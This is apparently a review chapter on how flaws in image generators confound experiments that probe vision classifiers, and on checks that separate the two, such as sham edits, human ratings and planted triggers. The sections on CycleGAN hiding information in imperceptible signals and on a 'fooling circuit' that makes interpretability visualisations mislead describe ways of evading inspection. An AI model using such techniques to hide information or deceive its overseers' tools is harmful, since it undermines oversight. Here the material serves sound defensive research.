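If ageing a face adds glasses to 40% of the images, and glasses raise a unit's value by 3, the average response to "age" is 1.2 even if the unit ignores age. More generally, suppose that one step along a latent direction changes the intended attribute by 1 and a second attribute by $c$. If the unit changes by $w_1$ and $w_2$ for each step in the two attributes, the measured slope is

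$$w_1 + c\,w_2$$

With $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 3$ and $c = 0.4$, this is again 1.2. Entanglement can also hide a real effect. If age itself lowers the unit by 1.2, the two effects cancel and the average curve is flat. The earrings that Balakrishnan and colleagues found on faces edited from male to female may have hidden an effect of skin tone in this way.

Individual response curves sometimes expose a generator artefact. In the glasses example, 40% of the curves jump by 3 and the rest stay flat. But if the generator adds glasses to every older face, all the curves rise together, and their shape doesn't show whether age or glasses caused the rise.

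### Content the generator adds by default

Activation maximisation produces a complete picture, including parts that don't affect the unit's activation, so the grass under a generated lawn mower may look like something that increases it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much their generator determined the look of its images. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. They cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. The same generator then produced images for units for both the ordinary and the altered classes. Images for the ordinary classes often had coherent objects, realistic colours and sharp detail, while those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail.

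The test shows that a unit can override the generator's usual output, but it doesn't cover features that don't affect the unit's activation. Each network had to distinguish normal pictures from altered ones, so training strongly favoured units that respond to the alteration. If a lawnmower unit doesn't respond to the ground, adding or removing grass doesn't change its activation, so the generator determines whether grass appears in the image.

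The generator's influence also depends on how strongly the search guides it. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues compared guided samples with unguided ones by kernel inception distance, a statistical measure of how much two sets of images differ. The distance was 0.32 between two unguided sets, but between guided and unguided sets it was 29.7 at a mean activation of 6.17 and 64.66 at 16.17. Weakly guided images are therefore closer to the generator's unguided output, and more of what they have in common may come from the generator. Zhou and colleagues advise interpreting such explanations relative to the chosen generator.

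Some content appears too often in generated images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* gives palm trees and wooden backgrounds as examples. If palms appear in 10% of beach photographs but 30% of generated beach images, the generated images that activate a beach unit will show palms three times as often as photographs would, even if the unit doesn't respond to palms.

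### Traces of upsampling and decoding

Generators usually build a picture from a coarse grid, doubling its height and width several times. One way to double a grid is to insert zeros between its values and let a convolution fill the gaps. A uniform row of 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which repeats every two pixels. Unless the convolution removes this alternation completely, a faint checkerboard remains. Odena and colleagues described this effect in 2016. Later doublings stretch the pattern, so three doublings can leave patterns that repeat every 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

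The other common method enlarges the grid and then applies a convolution. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, both methods can distort an image's frequency spectrum. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) reports severe frequency artefacts in every GAN architecture it examined. The artefacts were so regular that a linear boundary could separate generated images from real ones.

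#### Diffusion models

Recent diffusion models also leave traces in their images. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) shows regular peaks in the spectra of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3. These peaks typically correspond to patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. Photographs that had only passed through Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder also had peaks, though they were less visible.

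Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied inpainting, in which a diffusion model fills in a masked part of a photograph. The rest of the picture should stay the same, but its spectrum shifts because the whole image passes through the autoencoder. Encoding and decoding alone reproduced 97.3% of this shift, and the denoising network added 1.6%.

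Filtering out the peaks leaves other traces of the generator. Mandelli and colleagues filtered images from eight generators and retested five neural detectors of synthetic images. Only one lost much of its accuracy, finding about half as many fakes as before. The other four evidently relied mainly on other differences.

Resizing and compression can weaken the traces. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes a detector that found 97.4% of the unprocessed fakes in one test. That rate fell by only 2.7 percentage points when the images were shrunk to three-quarters of their size, but by 24.5 points when they were enlarged by half and by 19.0 when they were shrunk and then JPEG-compressed. Preparing a 512-pixel image for ResNet-50 usually shrinks it by more than a quarter, so the classifier may receive weaker traces than those in the original file.

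#### Do ordinary classifiers respond to them?

Unlike a detector, an ordinary classifier isn't trained to look for these traces. Even so, *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) finds that hidden activations in InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 differ between real and generated images. In its follow-up comparisons, the real image in a pair produced the higher activation in 54% to 97% of cases. The differences can't all be attributed to decoding, because a generated room may also contain different objects from a photographed one.

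Adamkiewicz and colleagues kept the content fixed. They passed a subset of ImageNet through an autoencoder and trained a classifier on the reconstructions. They then tested it on unaltered photographs and on photographs reduced to their high or low frequencies. The columns of the table show which autoencoder processed the training images.

| Accuracy on | No autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Flux |
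|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| High frequencies only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Low frequencies only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

Classifiers evidently learn to use fine detail in photographs that autoencoders lose or alter. In probing, a classifier trained on photographs receives decoded images. The experiment behind this finding did the reverse, so although its results give good reason to expect the probed classifier to respond to the missing or altered detail, they don't measure that response.

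If the generator leaves the same trace in every image in an experiment, subtracting the classifier's response to one image from its response to another removes most of the trace's effect. A researcher is more likely to mistake that effect for a response to the edit when comparing an edited image with the original photograph, or when the trace varies with the content. For example, replacing grass with smooth tarmac may also make a faint grid left by the generator more visible.

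### Signals hidden by training networks together

A generator can also learn to put information into an image where people cannot see it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of image. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs. Besides making the results look realistic, training reduced

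$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

for photographs $x$ and maps $y$. A map doesn't show every tree or roof detail, so it should not be possible to recover the photograph exactly. Yet $G$ reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a map in which that area looked solid grey.

A faint, high-frequency signal carried the information. Random noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression also destroyed it, while smoother noise had little effect. Chu and colleagues could make $G$ produce almost any chosen photograph by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map. The required signal became smaller as training went on, which suggests that $G$ was learning to decode it.

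#### Generators trained with the classifier

StylEx creates a similar incentive because it trains the generator to make reconstructions that produce the same classifier output as the original photograph. The generator could do this by drawing the relevant feature or by adding a pattern, too faint to see, that has the same effect on the classifier. Changing one latent coordinate might then alter both a visible lesion and the hidden pattern, and the researcher would attribute the whole change in the classifier's output to the lesion.

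Unlike the networks in CycleGAN, the classifier under test has fixed weights, so it cannot learn to read the signal. But it may not need to, since adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers already respond to tiny changes. The other training goals provide only partial protection. Moving every pixel value by one brightness level adds only 0.004 to the average pixel error, and CycleGAN hid its signal even though it also had discriminators to penalise unrealistic images.

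The StylEx results suggest that the risk varies by task. For perceived gender, training the generator with the classifier hardly changed the share of flipped predictions, so a hidden signal could have added very little. For diseased leaves, the share rose sharply. This increase could come from better drawing of the relevant features, from hidden patterns, or from both. Tests in which people recognise an attribute can't separate these explanations, because people may see the lesion while the classifier responds to something else.

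DGN-AM has a related weakness, because part of CaffeNet served as the comparison network when its generator was trained. Chu and colleagues warn that perceptual losses of this kind may encourage adversarial patterns. The risk is greatest when CaffeNet is also the classifier under test.

### Images that are invalid or have changed class

A search for misclassified images can end with a picture that no longer belongs to the task or that really shows another class. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They compared five methods:

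- DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of existing images.
- SINVAD searches the latent codes of a generator.
- Feature Perturbations alters the activations in a generator's early layers.
- DeepJanus represents a digit as a set of curves and changes their control points.

Each method had to make a classifier mislabel images of the digit 5 from MNIST or SVHN, or images of pizza from ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella collected 100 such images per method for each digit task and 20 for pizza, where they could not apply DeepJanus. They recruited 220 assessors through Mechanical Turk. Two assessors judged each image, either choosing a class or marking the image as outside the task. The researchers left out images on which the two disagreed about validity.

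The last column of the table gives the number of images that people accepted as valid and that kept their original label, calculated by multiplying the published rates.

| Task | Method | Valid, where both agreed | Label kept, among valid | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
| | SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
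| | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
| | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
| | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
| | SINVAD | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
| Pizza | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| | SINVAD | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
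| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

A generated image can be valid but no longer match its original label. People recognised most of SINVAD's images as house numbers but thought only 9% of those still showed a 5, their original label. A researcher who kept the original labels would have counted 100 classifier errors, but people confirmed only six of them.

Some of the lost labels may reflect the difficulty of SVHN, whose images are small and blurry. DLFuzz changes the pixels only slightly, yet people read just half of its valid images as a 5. Ratings of the unaltered photographs would show how many were already hard to read. The study also covered only one class per task, so the rates may not apply to other digits or objects.

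Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did poorly on SVHN and ImageNet because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's values within the range seen in training. In earlier work, they also found that images causing errors were more likely to be invalid when the classifier being tested was good. A good classifier makes fewer real mistakes near the starting image, so the search probably has to move further away to find one.

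#### Automatic validators

The study also tested two programs that use a VAE to judge validity. The VAE learns to reconstruct the classifier's training images, and the program rejects a new image if the VAE reconstructs it poorly. Overall, the two programs' judgments matched people's 78% of the time.

Both validity-checking programs accepted every generated ImageNet picture, including four SINVAD images that both assessors had rejected, out of ten on which the assessors agreed. ImageNet is so varied that the VAE had learned to reconstruct almost any combination of colours and textures, even an incoherent one. On SVHN, the programs made the opposite mistake and rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white digits, although people considered 61% of them valid. Neither program checks whether the label has changed, so if a generator turns a 5 into a convincing 1, the classifier's correct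 answer of 1 can still count as an error.

### Text guidance that changes the subject

A prompt can dominate an image even when the search also maximises a unit. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a second score, $f_c(x)$, to their tilted distribution:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x) + \eta f_c(x)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the value of a sparse-autoencoder feature in DINOv3, and $f_c(x)$ is CLIP's measure of how well the image matches a prompt describing a great white shark swimming close to the camera. The researchers compared four images with similar feature values.

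| Image | Feature value | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 17.7 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 40.8 |

The image content changed greatly as the CLIP score rose, but the feature value hardly changed. Someone who saw only the last image might conclude that the feature detects whatever the prompt added. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the prompt with a reference picture and rewarded similarity to its pixels, the images came to resemble the picture, again with nearly the same feature value.

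They also derived a lower limit on how far the second goal must move the distribution. Let $q_\beta$ be the distribution without text guidance. Any distribution with the same mean feature value and a mean CLIP score of at least $r$ has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q_\beta$ of at least

$$\sup_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{\eta r - \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}\big[e^{\eta f_c(x)}\big]\Big\}$$

This is above zero whenever $r$ exceeds the mean CLIP score under $q_\beta$. If those scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is $(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. Raising the mean score by three standard deviations therefore requires at least 4.5 nats.

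Four images are enough to show that such a change can happen, but too few to show how often. The problem could affect any search that combines a unit with a class name or descriptive words, including DiG-IN's edits of a photograph's class and the part of the DiffExplainer study that maximised a unit and its class together. Zhou and colleagues consider text guidance appropriate for explaining how a network behaves on a given class. The result is misleading if the researcher presents it as a picture of the unit alone.

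### Visualisations that can be made to mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who can alter a network can make its units produce almost any visualisation without noticeably changing the network's behaviour on photographs. The paper used the same generator-free method as the Tübingen studies, but some of its arguments also apply to generated images.

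#### The fooling circuit

Their first method adds a network $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation. Suppose $F$ is a unit that responds to feathers, $D$ is one that responds to donuts and $k$ is a large number. The altered unit is

$$A = \operatorname{ReLU}(D - kE) + \operatorname{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first part is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During a visualisation, $E = 0$ and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its preferred image draws a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every class unit of Inception V1. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ was right on 99.49% of test images.

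With a generator, the circuit would need to recognise generated images. The traces of upsampling and decoding make this feasible, but detection would probably be less reliable than for visualisations that start from noise, which look unlike photographs throughout the search. A generator's images look realistic from the start, and resizing would make them even harder to detect.

#### Silent units

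The second method needs no detector. It adds a component that outputs zero for photographs and activates only when the original unit responds more strongly than it does to any photograph. In one layer of ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

The method works because optimised images usually excite a unit far more than photographs do. It should fail if the generated images keep the unit's activation within its normal range. But images found by searching through a generator can also push activation beyond that range, as Xiao and Kreiman's evolved images usually did.

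#### Different paths through an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception V1. They measured how similarly a class's photographs and visualisations activated each layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, so these layers processed a visualisation of a cat no more like a photograph of a cat than like a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

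This result is specific to the visualisation method tested. Images from a good generator have more of the textures and shapes found in photographs, so they may activate the earlier layers more as photographs do. Whether they do has to be measured for each generator, and a high score would not prove that the images explain the unit's behaviour.

#### What a maximum cannot reveal

Their final argument is mathematical. Suppose a researcher knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and wants to predict its response to any other image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than

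$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For example, two units could have the same goldfish picture as their maximum and the same blank wall as their minimum, even though one responds strongly to every fish and the other only to that picture.

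The proof does not depend on where the images come from, so it applies to a single maximising image from DGN-AM or any other generator. In practice, the researcher knows even less, because the generator may be unable to produce the image that activates the unit most. However, the proof concerns the worst case and does not show that trained networks typically behave so differently from their visualisations.

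It also doesn't apply to the measurements in a response curve or a crossed test set, where the researcher records the unit's value for many images instead of inferring it from two. Predicting the response to a new image still requires an assumption, usually that similar images produce similar responses. Adversarial examples show that this assumption can fail even for images that look the same.

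## Checks that separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's

Six checks help to show whether a classifier's response comes from the feature under study or from a flaw in the generated images. They run roughly from least to most demanding, and a failure in one usually needs fixing before the next is worth running.

### Compare each photograph with its reconstruction

The researcher begins by passing each photograph through the generator without requesting any change, and records the unit's value before and after. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive this test from an axiom of causal reasoning: setting an attribute to the value it already has should change nothing. Let $f(x, p, p')$ be image $x$ after an edit that changes its attributes from $p$ to $p'$. Ideally $f(x,p,p) = x$, and a real generator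 misses this ideal by

$$\text{composition}^{(m)}(x,p) = d\big(x,\, f^{(m)}(x,p,p)\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between images and $f^{(m)}$ applies the empty edit $m$ times. Repeating the edit exaggerates any systematic damage, which makes it easier to see. To test a classifier, the researcher can replace $d$ with the change in the unit's value.

The check passes if both the average change and its spread are small compared with the effect the experiment is meant to detect. The spread matters because opposite changes cancel out, so the average can be small even when individual changes are large. If the check fails, comparing edited images with the original photographs is not a fair test. The researcher can then use the reconstructions as the baseline or look for a more accurate inversion.

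Visual inspection can miss changes in a reconstruction that affect the classifier. *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) reports that GAN inversions can look like the originals to people but lose local details that matter greatly for classification. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), a generator reconstructed ImageNet photographs from a classifier's scores. An adversarially trained classifier gave the reconstruction the same label as the original for only 54% of the photographs it had labelled correctly and 35% of those it had labelled incorrectly, although the two sets of reconstructions looked about equally good.

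Some image editors pass this check by design, because they always return the original image exactly when no attributes change. The editor in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) moves an image by the difference between two predictions, one for the old attributes and one for the new. That difference is zero when the attributes are the same, however badly the editor handles real changes. Adding glasses and then removing them is a harder test, and the exact guarantee does not cover it. However, *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless model that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on both tests.

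Experiments that start from random codes or prompts have no original photographs to compare with the generated images. The researcher can still pass a set of photographs through the same autoencoder to measure how much decoding alone changes the unit's activation.

### Make a sham edit

A sham edit includes the side effects of redrawing part of an image, which an empty edit does not. It changes something that should not matter to the classifier, by the same amount as the edit under study. If that edit adds glasses to a face, the sham might recolour the person's shirt. The researcher adjusts the sham's strength until both edits have the same average perceptual distance from the reconstruction. Redrawing the area around the eyes without adding glasses is a useful second sham, since it disturbs the same part of the picture.

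Suppose reconstruction changes the unit by $r$, the side effects of editing change it by $g$, and the intended attribute changes it by $e$. If the sham attribute itself has an effect $s$, the difference between the two edits is

$$(r+g+e)-(r+g+s) = e-s$$

The check passes if the intended edit has a clearly larger effect on the classifier than the sham edit, because the response then exceeds what this generator's edits produce in general. If the two edits have about the same effect, the experiment provides no evidence that the intended attribute matters. The sham edit may itself change something the classifier responds to, such as a shirt. Using several unrelated sham edits reduces this risk, and large differences between their effects suggest that at least one of them is unsuitable.

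If the classifier's gradient guides the main edit, it should guide the sham edit too. When Sobieski and colleagues made guided edits to random regions of photographs, most predictions still flipped. An unguided sham would have made the edits to the chosen regions look far more informative than they were.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies similar controls to models that answer questions about images. The researchers had an editor remove one object from each photograph and, as a control, told the same editor to preserve the content. Removing the object changed the models' answer probabilities more than the control edit did. The researchers also compared removing objects relevant to the question with removing irrelevant ones. The irrelevant removals resemble a sham edit, but they came from different photographs than the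 relevant ones, so making both removals in the same photograph would give a cleaner comparison.

### Have people rate the images

People should next judge whether each image belongs to the task, which class it shows and which attributes have changed. They should see the original, the main edit and the sham in random order, without knowing which change the researcher wanted. A list of attributes to rate, such as age, expression, lighting and jewellery, makes them more likely to notice unintended changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human ratings of synthetic faces for the same purpose.

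The images pass if nearly all of them are valid, the intended attribute has changed, and other attributes have changed no more than in the sham. If ageing a face also adds glasses, the researcher has measured the combined effect of age and glasses. Projection or a different editor may separate the two attributes. If neither does, the researcher has to name both in the conclusion.

An attribute classifier is cheaper than human raters but can make the same mistake that is being investigated. Monteiro and colleagues warn that such a classifier may rely on shortcuts if the attributes occur together in its training data. For instance, a classifier that detects age partly from glasses will detect a change in age when the generator has only added glasses.

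A few sample images from one prompt don't reliably show how the generator will behave with another. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), editing a man's photograph with the word "old" gave him glasses with one inversion prompt but not with another. People therefore need to rate images made with the experiment's exact prompts and settings.

Automatic filters reduce the number of bad images but don't remove the need for raters. In the object-removal study, filters rejected more than half of the candidate edits. Three people who did not know the purpose of the comparison then rated 60 of the remaining pairs. They judged that the editor had removed the right object in 93.3% of 180 ratings, and that the question still made sense in 86.1%.

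Researchers should decide which images to discard before looking at the classifier's responses. If a photograph's main edit fails, they should discard its sham edit too, so that both averages cover the same photographs.

### Repeat with an unrelated generator

An unrelated generator has different training data and a different decoder. Two fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are a poor choice because they normally share an autoencoder and can leave the same traces. Each generator needs its own reconstructions and sham edits. Human raters should also confirm that both generators change the attribute by a similar amount, since thick black glasses frames may affect a classifier more than thin wire ones.

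If the edit's effect, beyond that of a sham edit, has the same direction and a similar size with both generators, it probably isn't caused by a flaw in only one of them. Both generators could still share a flaw. For example, two generators trained on web photographs may both make people with glasses look older. If the results differ, at least one of them depends on how its generator draws the attribute, but the comparison does not show which.

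*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason to use more than one method. It compares nine tools that synthesise images to expose flaws in a classifier, each with its own assumptions about what images look like. People did best when they saw the output of all nine, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it was hard to predict which tool would succeed on a given flaw.

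### Confirm on real photographs

The most direct way to confirm a failure is to take pairs of real photographs, such as the same person with and without glasses in the same light. Existing photographs are easier to obtain, and Augustin and colleagues used a large web collection to confirm errors they had found with DiG-IN. But people who wear glasses in web photographs may also be older or dress differently, so these photographs can show that a failure occurs but not what causes it.

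Casper and colleagues' method, SNAFUE, automates the search for patches of real photographs that fool a classifier. It uses a generator to make patches that fool the classifier, then finds patches of real photographs that produce similar activations. It pastes these into other photographs and keeps the patches that cause the most errors. They developed it partly because a synthetic patch may influence a network through a hidden pattern rather than through what people see in it. A patch from a photograph contains no traces of the generator, although pasting can add its own artefacts.

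If real images reproduce the effect, it does not depend on the generator. If they don't, the generator may have caused it, or the real images may be too few or too different from the generated ones. A confidence interval for the effect on real images helps to distinguish these cases, because a narrow interval around zero contradicts the result from generated images, while a wide one is inconclusive.

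### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether glasses lower an age classifier's score for "young". The researcher adds glasses to 200 photographs of faces without them and measures the average change from the original score.

| Image | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | −0.3 |
| Sham edit (shirt colour) | −0.5 |
| Glasses added | −1.2 |

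The sham and glasses figures both include the effect of reconstruction. Reconstruction therefore accounts for 0.3 of the apparent effect of glasses and editing for another 0.2, which leaves 0.7. To find the uncertainty, the researcher subtracts the glasses score from the sham score for each photograph. If these 200 differences have a standard deviation of 2.0, the 95% interval is

$$0.7 \pm 1.96\times\frac{2.0}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.7 \pm 0.28$$

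or about 0.42 to 0.98. The interval excludes zero, but it allows only for the choice of photographs. It does not cover the choice of generator or sham.

Human ratings could change the interpretation. Suppose raters find that 60 of the faces with added glasses also look older. If the effect averages 2.1 on those 60 faces and 0.1 on the other 140, the overall average is still 0.7. Most of the effect would then come from faces that the edit also aged, so glasses alone might matter very little.

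A second generator could also overturn the conclusion. If its glasses lower the score by 0.6 and its sham edit lowers it by 0.5, the remaining effect is 0.1. Assuming the standard deviation is again 2.0, the interval is about −0.18 to 0.38. The researcher would then have to find out what the first generator had done differently, for example, whether it had drawn heavier frames or darkened the skin around the eyes.

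The two generators could also agree and both be wrong. Suppose each gives an effect of about 0.7, and the researcher then photographs 80 people with and without glasses. If real glasses lower the score by only 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.38, entirely below the original interval. For people like those 80, the researcher should reject the claim that glasses lower the score by 0.7 and look for a flaw that the generators share.

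### Test the procedure on a planted feature

These checks do not show how often the procedure misses a feature that the classifier uses. To find out, a researcher can train a classifier to rely on a known feature and see whether the whole procedure recovers it. The people who interpret the images should not know what the feature is. They should also examine a similar classifier that does not rely on the feature, because a procedure that finds a bias in every classifier cannot distinguish biased classifiers from unbiased ones.

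The planted feature must affect the classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, test this by adding the feature to images that the classifier puts in other classes. They count the feature as planted if the classifier then moves more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the feature, and treat the classifier as normal if it moves fewer than 10%.

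If the procedure recovers the feature and finds nothing similar in the normal classifier, it can detect at least one feature of that kind. If it misses a feature that clearly affects the classifier, finding nothing in another classifier is weak evidence that no such feature exists there.

#### Networks trained on altered images

Nguyen and colleagues ran one such check with three networks, each trained on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images were cut up for one network, recoloured for another and blurred for the third. DGN-AM's images for the altered classes showed the matching alteration.

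The ordinary and altered classes shared a network and a generator, so the differences between their images must come from what the units had learned. But Nguyen and colleagues knew which alterations to look for and judged the results from sample images. Each alteration also affected every training image in its class, which made it easy to find.

#### Age classifiers trained on skewed data

Carnemolla and colleagues planted a subtler bias to test DEXTER. They used the FairFace dataset to train two ResNet-18 networks to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from those aged 50 to 59. They trained one network on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group, and the other on data with equal numbers of men and women in both groups.

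For each class of each network, DEXTER searched for prompts and collected 50 images that the network assigned to that class. A language model then wrote a report from the images' captions, which had to end with a verdict on whether the class was biased. The reports on the skewed network noted a slight overrepresentation of men in the younger class and a predominance of women in the older class. Both reports on the balanced network found no significant bias.

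One hundred online participants rated how well each report identified the presence or absence of gender bias, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Carnemolla and colleagues also gave each report a similarity score, with a maximum of 1, by comparing it to a report that the same language model wrote from training photographs.

| Training data | Class | Human rating | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 20–29 | 4.20 | 0.92 |
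| Skewed | 50–59 | 4.10 | 0.91 |
| Balanced | 20–29 | 3.89 | 0.85 |
| Balanced | 50–59 | 3.88 | 0.91 |

The verdicts were right in all four cases, which would happen one time in 16 if each were an independent coin toss. Without the balanced network as a control, the men and women in the images could reflect whom Stable Diffusion tends to generate.

The ratings are less convincing, because participants already knew from the question whether the network had a gender bias. They could judge whether a report matched the right answer, but not whether it would have led them to that answer. Reports that follow the same template are also likely to have high similarity scores, so those scores need comparing with the scores for reports on different networks.

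The reports on the skewed network also listed biases that nobody had planted, including a preference for certain skin tones. The network may have learned these, or they may come from Stable Diffusion or the language model. The captioning instructions asked for ethnic features, which made skin tone more likely to appear in the reports.

#### Why unknown features are harder to find

Someone who knows the planted feature can look for it directly. Adebayo and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and tested three kinds of explanation that don't use generated images. Methods that highlight important pixels highlighted the tag when the test image contained it, but they also tended to do so for classifiers that didn't rely on it. They did poorly on the blur.

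In a study with 200 participants, only some knew about the possible false cues. None of the explanation methods led the uninformed participants to clearly reject a classifier that relied on such a cue. Informed participants rejected it only when they used concept activation, which measures the classifier's sensitivity to a named concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view, that some explanations can reveal unknown cues.

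The benchmark by Casper and colleagues is closer to these methods because several of its nine tools use an image generator. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. Four were small patches, such as a smiley; four were styles, such as jaguar fur; and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, whose presence made the network answer "cicada". For each tool, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from the synthesised images, choosing among eight options. On average, they chose correctly no more than half the time with any tool, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no tool worked for styles in general. Casper and colleagues note that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real flaws may be harder to find.

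*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) describes a follow-up with four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four. This shows that people can find features they were not told about, but both successful teams compared the tampered network with a clean one, which a researcher testing an ordinary classifier rarely has. Another team found that maximising a class score tended to hide the triggers behind the stronger, natural features of the class. A search could miss an unknown feature in the same way.

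Success on planted objects is therefore weak evidence that the procedure can detect styles, faint textures or combinations of features. A test is more useful if it includes several kinds of feature at different strengths, because the weakest one the procedure recovers gives a rough idea of what it can miss.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the experiment and to judge how far its conclusion extends. A report should state:

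- The generator, its exact version and any fine-tuning. Carnemolla and colleagues, for example, specify Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an adapter that reduces sampling to four steps.
- The sampling settings, including prompts, random seeds, guidance, truncation, number of steps and edit strength. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, who edit chest X-rays, give the range of their noise schedule and use the same settings for every task.
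- The number of images made and discarded, with the reason for each rejection. Kumar and colleagues drop edits whose match with the requested change, as measured by CLIP, falls below 0.1. DEXTER keeps only images that the classifier assigns to the target class, so readers also need to know how many attempts that took.
- The human checks: how many people rated each image, what they knew, what they were asked and how often they agreed.
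- The results for reconstructions and sham edits, next to the main result.
- The range of images to which the conclusion applies.

Discarding images narrows that range. The object-removal study kept 35.5% of the candidate edits from one dataset and 41.1% from the other, so its results apply to photographs from which the editor could cleanly remove a small object. In the glasses example, if only the first generator had been tried, we could conclude only that adding its style of glasses to faces like the 200 tested lowers the score by about 0.7 more than recolouring a shirt does. A claim about glasses in general would need other generators, other faces and real photographs.
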